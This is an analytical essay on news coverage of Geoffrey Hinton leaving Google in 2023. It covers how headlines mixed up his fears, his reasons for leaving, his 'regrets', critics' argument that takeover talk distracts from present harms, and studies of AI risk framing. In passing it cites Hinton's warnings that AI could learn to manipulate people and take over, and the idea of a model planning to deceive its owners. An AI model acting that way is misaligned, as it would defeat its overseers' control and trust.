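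This is a convenience sample of English-language headlines, mostly from large outlets, over articles and interviews that are still online. It leans towards instructive contrasts, which is why Fortune appears three times. Without Fortune, 12 headlines remain, of which eight mention no danger, two are about misuse and two are about takeover. Swapping the Spectator's British headline for its Australian one would change the original counts to seven, three and five, in the same order. Headlines that mention no danger are the most common in each version, but the gap between misuse and takeover is too small to mean anything.

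These 15 headlines are too few to show how common each kind was in the coverage as a whole. They also don't show how many people saw each one or what those people believed afterwards. Some may differ from what readers saw at the time, because editors often change headlines online. CNN, for example, updated its page on 3 May.

### Reports that kept the dangers apart

A second AP reporter, Matt O'Brien, focused on the differences in *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions* (O'Brien, 2023). He began by warning that computer scientists who were all sounding the alarm did not necessarily agree "on what those dangers are or how to prevent them". He then attributed a different danger to each of three people. Hinton doubted that humanity would survive if machines became smarter than people. Yoshua Bengio was mainly worried that people would exploit AI to destabilise democracies,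 carry out cyber attacks and spread disinformation. Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google, was mainly worried about discrimination and hate speech in the present.

The first version of O'Brien's story was published before Hinton's EmTech talk on 3 May and had only half a sentence on what he feared. The later version, which Courthouse News published as *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*, added Hinton's remarks about machines that learn from Machiavelli how to manipulate people. From these remarks, readers could see how a takeover might work without a bad actor, although O'Brien too left out Hinton's point about subgoals.

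Because O'Brien gave each person one danger, the article presents Hinton as worried only about survival and omits Hinton's fears about jobs and false content. A reader might conclude that Bengio cared about disinformation and Hinton did not. The headlines also left out part of O'Brien's point, which was that these people feared different things. AP's headline was about disagreement over solutions. Fortune's headline for the same story included the words "not everyone thinks the situation is so dire", which would have led readers to expect an argument about how frightened to be.

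Public television did best at keeping Hinton's worries separate. On 5 May, Bennett asked him about the risks, in the plural, and let him go through several before he reached the one he wanted to discuss. Later Bennett asked whether the problem was the technology or the people behind it. "It's the combination," Hinton said in the transcript by Bennett and Cuevas. That answer fairly sums up why reporters found his worries hard to separate. On 9 May, on Amanpour and Company, Hari Sreenivasan asked about white-collar workers losing their jobs. Hinton answered that there were "a lot of different things we need to worry about", and discussed AI takeover, jobs and fakes one by one.

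Both programmes had an advantage over a newspaper report because they could broadcast Hinton's answers in the order he gave them, after the questions that prompted them, so nobody had to decide where to put a quotation. But print reporters could make the distinction too. The Guardian's interview, which Technology Times reposted, warned of an existential threat to civilisation "without anyone involved acting maliciously at all", which rules out the misreading that AP's story had made likely.

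On 8 May, Fortune (2023) covered three of Hinton's worries in one sentence, reporting that AI systems might take over, or bad actors might use AI to divide society and gain power, "and that's all before the threat of job losses". The same article was less careful about climate change, summarising Hinton's view as being that its threat "doesn't compare". Hinton had told Reuters that AI "might end up being more urgent", but had insisted that climate change was "a huge risk too".

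### The case for a short headline

A headline writer on 1 May had about ten words to report that a famous scientist had left Google to warn people. Most readers would not have known Hinton's name, so the headline needed a nickname or description as well as a mention of Google, which left two or three words for what he feared. "Dangers" was accurate, and Hinton used the word himself when he wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI". His worries are also connected, because AI had improved much faster than he expected and better AI makes each of them worse.

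By this standard, the eight general headlines did not conflate Hinton's worries, because they named no danger to which they could attach the wrong reason. The specific headlines told readers more, but someone who saw only Business Insider's would have thought that Hinton was worried about Putin and Ron DeSantis, then the governor of Florida, and someone who saw only KSL's would not have learned of his worry about bad actors. Of the 15 headlines, only Fortune's made a claim that its source did not support, by using the word "because".

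Lack of space only partly excuses the headlines, however. An 11-word headline, the same length as the BBC's, could have named three dangers and still fitted Metz's article: "AI 'godfather' quits Google, fearing fakes, job losses and machine takeover". This version drops Hinton's name, though, and suggests that all three dangers are equally close, a mistake that Metz's phrases about time were meant to prevent.

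A subheading could have corrected this. Smithsonian's explained that AI might soon become smarter than people "and even manipulate" them. The Times subheading could have listed Hinton's worries about false content now, jobs soon and a threat to humanity later, but instead it said that he "worries it will cause serious harm".

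## Why Hinton left and whether he regretted his work

Reporters also conflated three claims about Hinton himself: that he left Google to warn people about AI, that he left to criticise Google, and that he regretted his life's work. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction reproduced a headline from The Verge that combined two of them: "'Godfather of AI' quits Google with regrets and fears about his life's work".

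Claims about why Hinton left affect how much weight people give his warning. Someone who gives up a senior job to warn the public seems to have made a sacrifice, which is a reason to think he means what he says. Someone who was about to retire anyway gave up less, and someone with a grievance against his employer might exaggerate.

### His reasons for leaving

Hinton told Lazarus on 1 May 2023 that his reasons for leaving Google were "complicated". A year later, he told Nicholas Thompson that he had left for several reasons, not only to talk about the dangers of AI (Digital Watch, *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, 2024). The table shows what he said in seven interviews over two years.

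| Date | Source | Age | Freedom to speak | Other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2023 | Lazarus | He found technical work harder | He did not want to censor himself | His praise for Google would be more credible |
| 1 May 2023 | BBC | "It's time to retire" | Not mentioned | His praise for Google would be more credible |
| 3 May 2023 | Coconote (EmTech) | His memory was worse and he forgot things when programming | He agreed when Heaven suggested it | He had changed his mind about brains and computers, and a colleague urged him to speak |
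| 9 May 2023 | Amanpour and Company | Not mentioned | He did not want to have to consider Google's interests | His praise for Google would be more credible |
| 31 May 2024 | Digital Watch | He had decided to retire at 75 anyway | He wanted to speak freely | Other people who were scared encouraged him |
| 14 June 2024 | University of Edinburgh | "Because I was old" | He "used the opportunity" to warn people | None |
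| June 2025 | The Singju Post | The main reason | It determined the exact date | None |

He also told MIT Technology Review in May 2023 that he wanted to do more philosophical work.

Age comes up in six of the seven interviews, but Metz gave Hinton's age without presenting it as a reason for leaving. The AP story that Fortune (2023) ran on 4 May said he resigned "specifically to share his concerns", which is too strong. Some reporters who spoke to Hinton or heard him speak were more accurate. The BBC included his remark about retirement, and Brown wrote that he had left "in part because of his age".

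Hinton emphasized his age more as a reason for leaving as time passed, perhaps because his memory of the decision had changed. In the 2024 interview he said both that he would have retired anyway and that he decided to leave "so that I could speak freely". Both can be true if he was ready to retire because of his age and left in April to warn about AI. He told Steven Bartlett in 2025 that he chose exactly when to leave so he could talk freely at a conference, evidently EmTech Digital.

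The encouragement from colleagues also fits those dates. Hinton told the EmTech audience that a mid-career professor he thought very highly of had urged him to speak out, because people would listen to him and were blind to the danger. In 2024 he said such conversations began around March 2023 and named one person involved, evidently Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto. Hinton gave Google notice in March or April.

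Hinton left partly to warn people, but Google had not silenced him. While he still worked there, he had discussed on CBS the possibility of AI wiping out humanity, and he told Bartlett that Google had encouraged him to stay and research AI safety however he liked. When Hari Sreenivasan asked on 9 May what he could say now that he couldn't have said a few months earlier, Hinton answered, "Not much, really."

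Hinton's restraint came from his own scruples. He told Sreenivasan that it wasn't honest to take a company's money and then ignore its interests when talking to the media. Censoring himself could still have kept him from saying things that mattered, perhaps as much as a ban from his employer would have.

Editing could also remove Hinton's other reasons for leaving. In the trailer for Bartlett's podcast, which appears in Metacast's *Godfather of AI*, Hinton says he left "so that I could talk freely at a conference". In the full interview, he first says he left mainly because he was 75 and wanted to retire, and gives the conference only as his reason for choosing the date.

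### Whether the Times implied that he left to criticise Google

On 1 May Hinton wrote on Twitter that "Cade Metz implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He said he had actually left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly".

He soon softened the complaint. "Maybe I over-reacted," he wrote, explaining that he had thought people could easily read the article that way. When someone called the Times "garbage", he defended its reporters and said, "I was just correcting a nuance." Truth or Fiction collected these tweets and correctly concluded that he had resigned to discuss the risks of AI, but the only risk it named was false information.

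Metz wrote that Hinton had quit to speak freely about "the risks of A.I.", not to criticise Google. But in the paragraph before, he described Hinton as joining "a growing chorus of critics" who say that the biggest technology companies are "racing toward danger". He later added that Hinton did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit.

The most important passage comes further down, where Metz reported Hinton's view that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology "until last year", taking care not to release anything harmful. Metz added that Microsoft had since put a chatbot into Bing and that Google was now "racing to deploy the same kind of technology". Because the praise covered Google only until the previous year, a reader who remembered the companies racing toward danger could reasonably conclude that Hinton thought Google had stopped behaving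 responsibly and that he had left so he could say so.

That conclusion doesn't follow, though, because someone can wait until after leaving a company to criticize it without having left in order to do so. Hinton's second thoughts were therefore more accurate than his first tweet. The article was easy to misread as claiming that he left to criticize Google, but it did not make that claim.

Hinton also agreed with most of what Metz had reported about Google. He told Lazarus the same day that Google had held back its chatbots while it was ahead, and that once Microsoft had ChatGPT, "there was no choice" but to release them. He disagreed with Metz's account over blame, which he placed on competition.

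His praise was also more qualified than "very responsibly" suggests. Royle (2023), in *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*, quoted him telling the Guardian that Google was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect under capitalism, but was legally obliged to serve its shareholders rather than everybody. That criticism applied equally to Google's competitors. Hinton called himself a socialist and objected to private ownership of "the means of computation". In 2025 he told Bartlett that Google had possibly held its chatbots back to protect its reputation.

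Other reporters simplified the "proper steward" passage in Google's favour. Prakash wrote that Hinton had told the Times that Google "has been" a proper steward, but left out "until last year", and with it the change that worried Hinton.

DW reported Hinton's denial near the top of its story on 2 May, and Brown wrote that Hinton didn't think Google had done anything wrong. A week later Hinton still complained to Sreenivasan that "everybody" wanted to say he had left because Google was doing bad things. He said this was "more or less the opposite of the truth", since he could defend Google more credibly from outside. "Everybody" was an exaggeration, but his account of his motives matched what he had told the BBC and Lazarus on the first day.

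### "A part of him" and "slight regrets"

Metz wrote in his third paragraph, "A part of him, he said, now regrets his life's work." Metz was paraphrasing, so readers could not tell what Hinton's exact words were.

Two days later at EmTech, Heaven asked Hinton whether he had regrets. According to Coconote's transcript, Hinton replied that Metz had "tried very hard to get me to say I had regrets" and that he had eventually said "maybe slight regrets", which "got reported as has regrets". He then said that he had made no bad decisions in his research and didn't really have any regrets about it.

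The two versions are closer than Hinton's complaint suggests, because "a part of him" limits the regret much as "slight" does. They differ more in what he regretted. "His life's work" covers half a century of research, while Hinton did not tell the EmTech audience what his slight regrets were about. Hinton is the only source for the claim that Metz pressed him, but if it is true, Metz gave prominence to something that Hinton had been reluctant to say.

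Hinton had already denied the regret on 1 May, when Lazarus asked whether he regretted his life's work. "I don't really have regrets," Hinton said, and then gave the same excuse he had given Metz, that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. He had used this thought to console himself in the Times, but in the Spectator it helped to explain why he had little to regret.

The excuse is only partly convincing. Hinton told the EmTech audience that many groups had discovered backpropagation, so somebody else would probably have built these systems eventually. But he had kept working on neural networks when most researchers thought they were a waste of time. Without him the technology might have arrived later, and a delay would matter to someone who thinks people need more time to make AI safe.

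He also gave Lazarus a better defence, saying that the benefits had looked great and certain while the risks seemed distant and uncertain. He said the decision might have turned out to be "unfortunate" but was "a wise decision at the time". Metz reported that when people used to ask Hinton how he could work on something potentially dangerous, he would paraphrase Robert Oppenheimer, who led the effort to build the atomic bomb, about pursuing whatever is "technically sweet". Hinton knew about the possible danger but thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, or even further.

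### How the regret grew

Other outlets soon dropped Metz's qualification that only part of Hinton regretted his work. The BBC reported that Hinton had announced his resignation "in a statement to the New York Times, saying he now regretted his work", although he had given the newspaper an interview, not a statement. IBTimes UK's *The 'Godfather of AI' quits Google and warns us all* made the regret part of a retirement announcement and extended it to his "pioneering research on neural networks". TIME later presented the regret as part of his reason for leaving, writing in a profile that he had left to speak freely about the dangers of AI and about "his regrets over helping bring that technology into existence".

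Fortune's writers also gave different reasons for Hinton's regret. Three days after Prakash blamed misuse, Royle wrote that Hinton regretted his life's work "because of the threat it poses to humanity". Royle's article appeared the day after Hinton told the EmTech audience that he didn't really have regrets.

The Times returned to the subject on 30 May, when its podcast The Daily released an episode with Metz called *The Godfather of A.I. Has Some Regrets* (2023). "Some" is a fair qualification, but the title made regret the main news about Hinton on the day he signed the extinction statement.

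Hinton explained his regret most clearly in October 2024, after he won the Nobel Prize. Scienceline reported that when a journalist asked about the Times article, he distinguished two kinds of regret. One is guilt about doing something "you knew you shouldn't have done". The other is about something you would do again in the same circumstances, although it "may in the end not turn out well". He said he had only the second kind.

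"Regret" has more than one meaning, so reporters could describe the same position in opposite ways. Physics World wrote that Hinton "does have some regrets", and the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Nobel prize in physics goes to machine learning pioneers Hopfield and Hinton* (2024) reported that he "regretted some of his research" but would do the same again. Two months later, CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024) reported that he "doesn't regret the work". All three descriptions are defensible because each article explained what he meant.

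The Daily Beast's *‘Godfather of AI’ Who Regretted His Life’s Work Wins Nobel Prize* is harder to defend. It repeated the 2023 story 17 months after Hinton had disputed even a weaker version, and it left out the words "a part of him". The only support it gave was Hinton's line about the normal excuse.

CKPG Today also reported a more specific regret from Hinton: "I wish I'd thought about safety earlier." This regret is about what he neglected rather than the research itself, so it fits his other statements better than remorse for his life's work would. When Bartlett asked him in 2025 what he would have done differently in his career, Hinton talked about spending more time with his wife and children.

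Hinton said more recently that people might have been better off without AI, a remark TechRadar quoted in the headline *‘It might be that we would have been better off never developing it’*. He was talking about how things may turn out, which does not mean that he now thinks he was wrong to do the research.

### Errors that lasted

The mistaken story about Google reached the academic literature. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) says Hinton told Amanpour and Company he was going to leave, chiefly so that he could "freely criticize the tech giant". He had already left by then, and in that interview he called a very similar story nearly the opposite of the truth. The paper cites Heaven's article in MIT Technology Review, which came from a different interview.

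They added that concern about the "potentially devastating impacts of Google's AI systems" had motivated his departure. The mistake does not affect their analysis of arguments about existential risk, but it changes what Hinton was warning about. If his concern were Google's systems, people could avoid much of the danger by making Google more careful. Hinton's argument about a takeover applies to any company that builds a sufficiently capable system, even if the company behaves well.

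In *Godfather of AI*, an article for the technology conference organiser Web Summit, Boran wrongly named Hinton alongside Elon Musk as a signatory of the March 2023 pause letter. Boran wrote that Hinton left Google several weeks later to bring "this message to a wider audience". Metz had reported on 1 May that Hinton did not sign the letter. Boran may have confused it with the extinction statement, which Hinton did sign.

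Boran otherwise reported Hinton's June 2023 talk at Collision in some detail and noted that he had left Google on good terms, so readers had little reason to doubt the sentence about the letter. They would have concluded that Hinton wanted AI companies to pause. But Hinton had told the EmTech audience that stopping might be rational but would not happen, and that it was "silly to sign petitions saying please stop now".

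## The objection that the takeover warning draws attention from present harms

In May 2023, some former Google employees objected to Hinton's warning. They had criticised AI while working at the company and, by their own accounts, left under pressure. They complained that he had spoken too late, that he ranked the dangers wrongly, and that talk of a takeover would draw attention away from people AI was already harming. These complaints need separate answers, because a warning that comes late or distracts people may still be correct.

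### Timnit Gebru's paper and the question on CNN

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a paper with six colleagues on the dangers of large language models. They worried that the models would pick up prejudices from their training text. Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) gives an example from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. When researchers typed "the white man worked as", it continued with a police officer, a judge, a prosecutor and the president. For "the Black man worked as", it wrote "a pimp for 15 years". Filtering the training data can also cause problems, because a filter that removes slurs also removes the writing of people who have reclaimed them.

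Gebru told MIT Technology Review that, a week before Thanksgiving, a Google vice president ordered her team to retract the paper. She spent the holiday writing a six-page response. The vice president replied by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or taken the authors' names off it. According to Rolling Stone India, Gebru then offered to remove her name if Google met certain conditions, including telling her who had reviewed the paper, and said she would otherwise consider resigning. She was no longer at Google by 2 December. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google maintained that she had resigned. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, said the paper "ignored too much relevant research", but in 2021 he apologised for how the company had handled her departure. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, the same year.

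Jake Tapper raised this history in an interview with Hinton on 2 May 2023 (CNN, 2023). Tapper said that Google had forced Gebru out for voicing "his concerns", and asked whether Hinton wished he had stood behind the whistleblowers more. Hinton pointed out that Gebru is a woman, then said that the whistleblowers' concerns were "rather different" from his and that it was easier to voice concerns after leaving a company. He added that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of AI systems becoming more intelligent than people and taking over. He did not say whether he wished he had supported them more, and Tapper moved on.

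### Whether Hinton spoke too late

Mitchell told the Associated Press, in the story Fortune ran on 3 May, that she was upset Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's exit. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, had helped organise Google employees against a contract to build image recognition for military drones. In Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour".

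It is unfair to complain that Hinton should have warned about a takeover earlier, because until early 2023 he thought that AI smarter than people was decades away. He told The New Yorker that he was "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks". The complaint is stronger for misuse, which had worried him for years. Olson's *Warnings from AI’s ‘godfather’ should have come sooner* cited a 2015 article that described him talking to another researcher about how politicians could use AI to terrorise people.

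But Whittaker mainly complained about a lack of solidarity. She argued that people can raise concerns effectively only if it is safe to do so, and that senior colleagues who stay silent when a company retaliates are "tacitly endorsing" the retaliation. Hinton could have defended Gebru's right to publish her worries without sharing them. He told Rolling Stone India that he had never dealt with Gebru at Google and had decided not to comment publicly because colleagues he trusted disagreed about what had happened. That is a good reason not to take sides on whether Google fired her, but a weaker reason to say nothing about a company ordering its researchers to withdraw a paper. By 15 December 2020, more than 2,600 other Google employees had signed a petition against her dismissal, most of whom presumably had less job security than Hinton.

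Whittaker also responded to Hinton's remark that speaking out is easier after leaving. "If personal ease is your metric, then you're not wrong," she said, but she thought employees could achieve more by jointly refusing to work. Leaving can also have some effect. Olson quoted a tweet by Catherine Olsson, who worked at the AI company Anthropic and often thought about when she would quit, saying that Hinton's move would influence her.

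Whittaker's objection to the attention Hinton received was about whose warnings people believe. Thalen, in *Google's ex-AI chief praised for speaking out*, quoted a tweet in which she accepted that AI poses risks but said that women "rang the AI alarm years ago" and that companies had punished them for it. She told Fast Company that the public seemed to think, "finally we're hearing it from the father, so it must be true." Fame has no bearing on the quality of Hinton's argument or his critics' arguments. But the critics had been giving a different warning. Gebru's paper was about what language models were already doing to people, and Hinton's argument about subgoals did not come from her.

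### Whether he ranked the dangers wrongly

Mitchell also objected that Hinton was passing over discrimination, hate speech and "nonconsensual pornography of women" to "worry about something farther off". She called being able to do so a privilege.

The four worries that reporters most often attributed to Hinton do not include bias and discrimination, but in this case the reporters were not to blame, because Hinton himself said little about either. In the PBS interview of 5 May by Bennett and Cuevas, he mentioned "risks of bias and discrimination" only as something many others already talked about. At the Collision conference in June, he asked only that a new system be significantly less biased than what it replaces.

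That test suits a hiring tool, because an employer can compare its choices with those of the recruiters it replaces. It works less well for facial recognition. Gebru and the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini found that such systems misclassified darker-skinned women up to 34.7% of the time and white men 0.8% of the time. A system like this could make fewer mistakes overall than human witnesses and still make most of them about Black women. Rolling Stone India reported that police arrested Porcha Woodruff after a false match when she was eight months pregnant and held her for 11 hours.

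Hinton's labelling rule for AI-made videos would not deal with the pornography either, because a fake pornographic video of a real woman can humiliate her even if everyone knows it is fake.

Whittaker thought it "stunning" that anyone would say present harms were not existential, when Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers feel them most acutely. Hinton used "existential" for threats to humanity as a whole, while Whittaker used it for anything that can ruin a person's life. Wrongful arrests are existential in her sense, but no number of them would be in his. Hinton's word was bound to sound dismissive, but the disagreement about wording does not settle which danger deserves more effort.

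Whether the takeover warning deserves attention that could go to present harms depends largely on how likely a takeover is. Whittaker told Fast Company that she saw no evidence of a "spark of consciousness" in large models and that people could still unplug the servers. Hinton's argument does not require consciousness, but if a takeover were nearly impossible, its severity would hardly matter and Mitchell would be right to rank present harms first.

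Whittaker also suggested a motive, imagining Hinton thinking that present harms don't affect a man with millions of dollars and investments in AI companies, whereas a superintelligence would end the power of "men like me". Rumman Chowdhury, who used to lead Twitter's ethics team, made a similar point to Rolling Stone about the wealth, race and sex of people who fear an AI catastrophe. These points may help explain which dangers rich men notice, but they cannot show that the men are wrong about the danger. Gebru focused on money. She told the Guardian that the AI boom "feels like a gold rush", as Fortune (2023) reported, and in June 2023 she questioned the credibility of people who invest heavily in AI and then warn that it could end the world.

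When Rolling Stone asked Hinton that summer whether he stood by his CNN remark, he gave a better and more careful answer than he had given Tapper. He still considered the replacement of humans as the most intelligent beings "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", but he added that bias and discrimination were happening now and needed to be confronted urgently. The two answers are consistent, since a less severe danger can be more urgent.

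### The argument that takeover crowds out other harms

Hinton's warning about an AI takeover could be correct and still draw attention away from present harms. This objection, now usually called the Distraction Argument, has three premises.

1. The public, reporters and politicians can pay attention to only so many dangers.
2. Stories about a takeover use up attention that would otherwise go to present harms.
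3. Laws and research money follow attention.

If all three premises are true, every prominent warning about a takeover leaves people like Woodruff with less protection. The critics have reasons for each premise. Editors have limited space, and a machine that might end humanity makes a more dramatic story than a biased résumé scanner. Companies may also prefer to discuss systems that do not exist yet, because rules for those systems would not affect the products they sell today. Whittaker said such talk was distracting people from the fact that "a handful of corporations" control the technology. A June 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Even Aidan Gomez of Cohere called talk of extinction "harmful to those real pragmatic policy efforts".

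Geoff Bennett put the objection to Hinton on PBS. "I don't want to distract from those," Hinton replied, meaning misinformation, fraud and discrimination. He said people should be working on them too and that he just wanted to "add this other existential threat".

Whatever Hinton intended, his warning could distract people from present harms. The word "add" also implies that attention can grow. Suppose a newspaper publishes 40 articles about AI a year, ten of them on discrimination. If interest in a takeover raises the total to 80, discrimination's share falls from 25% to 12.5%, but readers still get ten articles about it. If the editor has room for only 40, gives half to takeover and halves the coverage of every other topic, readers get five. The critics' argument requires takeover coverage to replace some coverage of present harms, as in the second case.

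Hinton's proposal to spend about as much on controlling AI as on making it more powerful fits the first case better. It would take money from AI development rather than from research on discrimination, which would presumably count as work on the "bad side effects" that he also wanted to minimise. Governments and companies might not spend the money that way.

Swoboda and colleagues examined the Distraction Argument in 2025 and found it largely unsupported. They divided it into claims that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT more simply explained both the investment and the fear. Against the claim about legislation, they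 noted that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

These examples show that politicians kept dealing with present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned a takeover. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing biased text from training data may do nothing to prevent a takeover. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he is not neutral, though anyone can check their reasoning.

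### What happened when people read the headlines

The best direct evidence on the second premise comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines with opening text about existential risks. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

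Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed their answers.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
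| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually look for one below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four P values would fall below 0.05 by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted the values upwards.

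The headlines made people somewhat more worried that AI could cause a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harms, and in the first study they slightly increased it. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

One result supports the critics. In the second study, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the P value was adjusted. The larger third study did not reproduce the drop. Its estimate and unadjusted P value imply a true effect between about −0.2 and +0.4, so reading about existential risks may still distract people slightly from immediate harms, but probably not by as much as the second study suggested.

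Compared with people who read nothing, participants who saw existential-risk headlines did not miss any others, whereas a newspaper that puts a takeover on its front page has to leave something else off. The experiments therefore test whether fear of one danger reduces fear of another, but not what happens when readers never see the other story. Participants also answered immediately after reading five headlines, so the results are weak evidence about the effect of months of coverage. Hoes was suitably cautious in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

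Takeover stories may not hold attention very well anyway. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and reported that concern about AI rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. They also reported that campaigns about extinction had not mobilised the public for long.

### Funding, regulation and newsrooms

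A legislator or research funder could neglect present harms even if ordinary readers did not. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, therefore consider the question still contested. They accept that the experiments count against a simple effect on individuals, but say that the effects on funding, regulation and the choice of experts remain open.

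*Regulating AI* (2026) provides some evidence on American state governments. It compares the risks in reports by state AI committees with those in research papers on how people interact with computers.

| Risk | Research papers that discuss it | State reports that discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | 61% |
| Misinformation | 46% | 44% |
| Relying on AI too much | 32% | 27% |
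| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | 48% | None |

The committees' reports discussed discrimination and did not mention takeover, despite the publicity that Hinton and others had won for the idea. Takeover therefore cannot have displaced other topics in these reports, which counts against the third premise. But reports are not laws, and how often they mention a risk is only a rough guide to how seriously a state takes it.

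Existing law may also influence which harms get attention. *Brainrot* (2026) suggests that technology companies prioritize discrimination and harmful content partly because regulations already cover them, but acknowledges that its list of causes relies heavily on the researchers' own perceptions.

The critics have a better case at higher levels of government. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about a "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament in September 2023. A year later, Yoshua Bengio became chair of a working group on Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They also cite the California bill on catastrophic risk that the Center for AI Safety helped draft, though Newsom vetoed it. These cases show that people who fear a takeover have gained influence. To show that others lost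 out as a result, Bareis and colleagues would have had to track budgets or laws over time, but they reviewed the assumptions in 81 academic papers about existential risk.

A House of Lords committee sided with the critics, saying that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

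The definition of AI safety may affect research funding more than press coverage does. *Whose Safety?* (2026) describes how the leading AI developers' frameworks define AI safety as protection against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Under that definition, a study of racial stereotypes in a language model usually counts as ethics, so it might not qualify for a grant reserved for safety. This could happen even if news stories distracted no one, so a survey of readers would not detect it. The paper does not measure how much money researchers lose this way.

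*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) makes the broader claim that funders favour visible, future-oriented projects over work on bias. However, the paper is about robot rights, so the speculative harms it discusses are harms to machines, whereas Hinton was warning about what machines might do.

The two kinds of research also overlap. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) notes that researchers in both fields want to understand how opaque models work and to keep people in charge of complex systems. A method that revealed why a model rejected a job applicant might also reveal that the model was planning to deceive its owners, so money spent on that method could serve both fields.

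Press coverage of Hinton offers evidence both for and against this objection. Korn's written story for CNN about the Tapper interview left out the exchange about Gebru, so its readers learned about the takeover warning but not about the people who had warned of other dangers before Hinton. Yet his resignation gave reporters a reason to interview Mitchell and Whittaker and to retell how Gebru left Google.

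## What studies of AI news show about mixing different risks

Studies of thousands of other articles about AI can partly show whether the coverage of Hinton was typical. They measured how often reporters warned about AI in general terms and which dangers they named, but none measured how often reporters conflated different dangers.

### How researchers measure risk in the news

The simplest method is to read headlines and assign each one to a theme, such as danger or explanation, which works for a few hundred headlines. For larger samples, researchers often use a computer to count words or topics. Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, grouped 3,098 articles by their vocabulary and searched them for words linked to four risks: surveillance, biased data, cyber-war or cyber-crime, and "information disorder", their term for false content. The search did not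 cover job loss or takeover, two of Hinton's four worries.

Frame semantics labels the kind of situation a sentence describes and the part each phrase plays in it. The labels identify who is warning whom, which word counts also don't show. In the sentence "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" signals a warning frame, in which the artists are the speakers and the use of the images is the topic.

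### More warnings, many of them unspecified

*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) uses frame semantics to analyze 49,120 sentences that mention AI. The sentences came from 5,846 articles on 18 of the most visited open-access news sites in English, including the BBC, CNN, the Guardian and the Times of India. The articles date from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, and ChatGPT was released midway through that period.

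They report a tenfold rise in media attention after the release in their abstract, but their own counts rose a little over sixfold, from an average of 132 articles a month to 842. Coverage grew about tenfold on the five Indian sites.

The share of articles containing at least one frame related to danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. That is a modest change for someone who reads only about AI, but because there were so many more articles, the number with such frames rose from about 50 a month to nearly 380. Warning frames grew fastest, from 37 to 845, which tripled their share of all frames. In 18% of warning frames, the phrase for the speaker included the word "AI", as in "AI pioneer".

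Two of the researchers each read the same 400 sentences containing danger-related frames, half from before ChatGPT and half from after, to see what the danger was. The table shows how many sentences they thought presented AI as the source of the danger, and which dangers they found.

| Danger in the sentence | Before, first reader | Before, second reader | After, first reader | After, second reader |
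|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or another danger to humanity | 23 | 21 | 33 | 35 |
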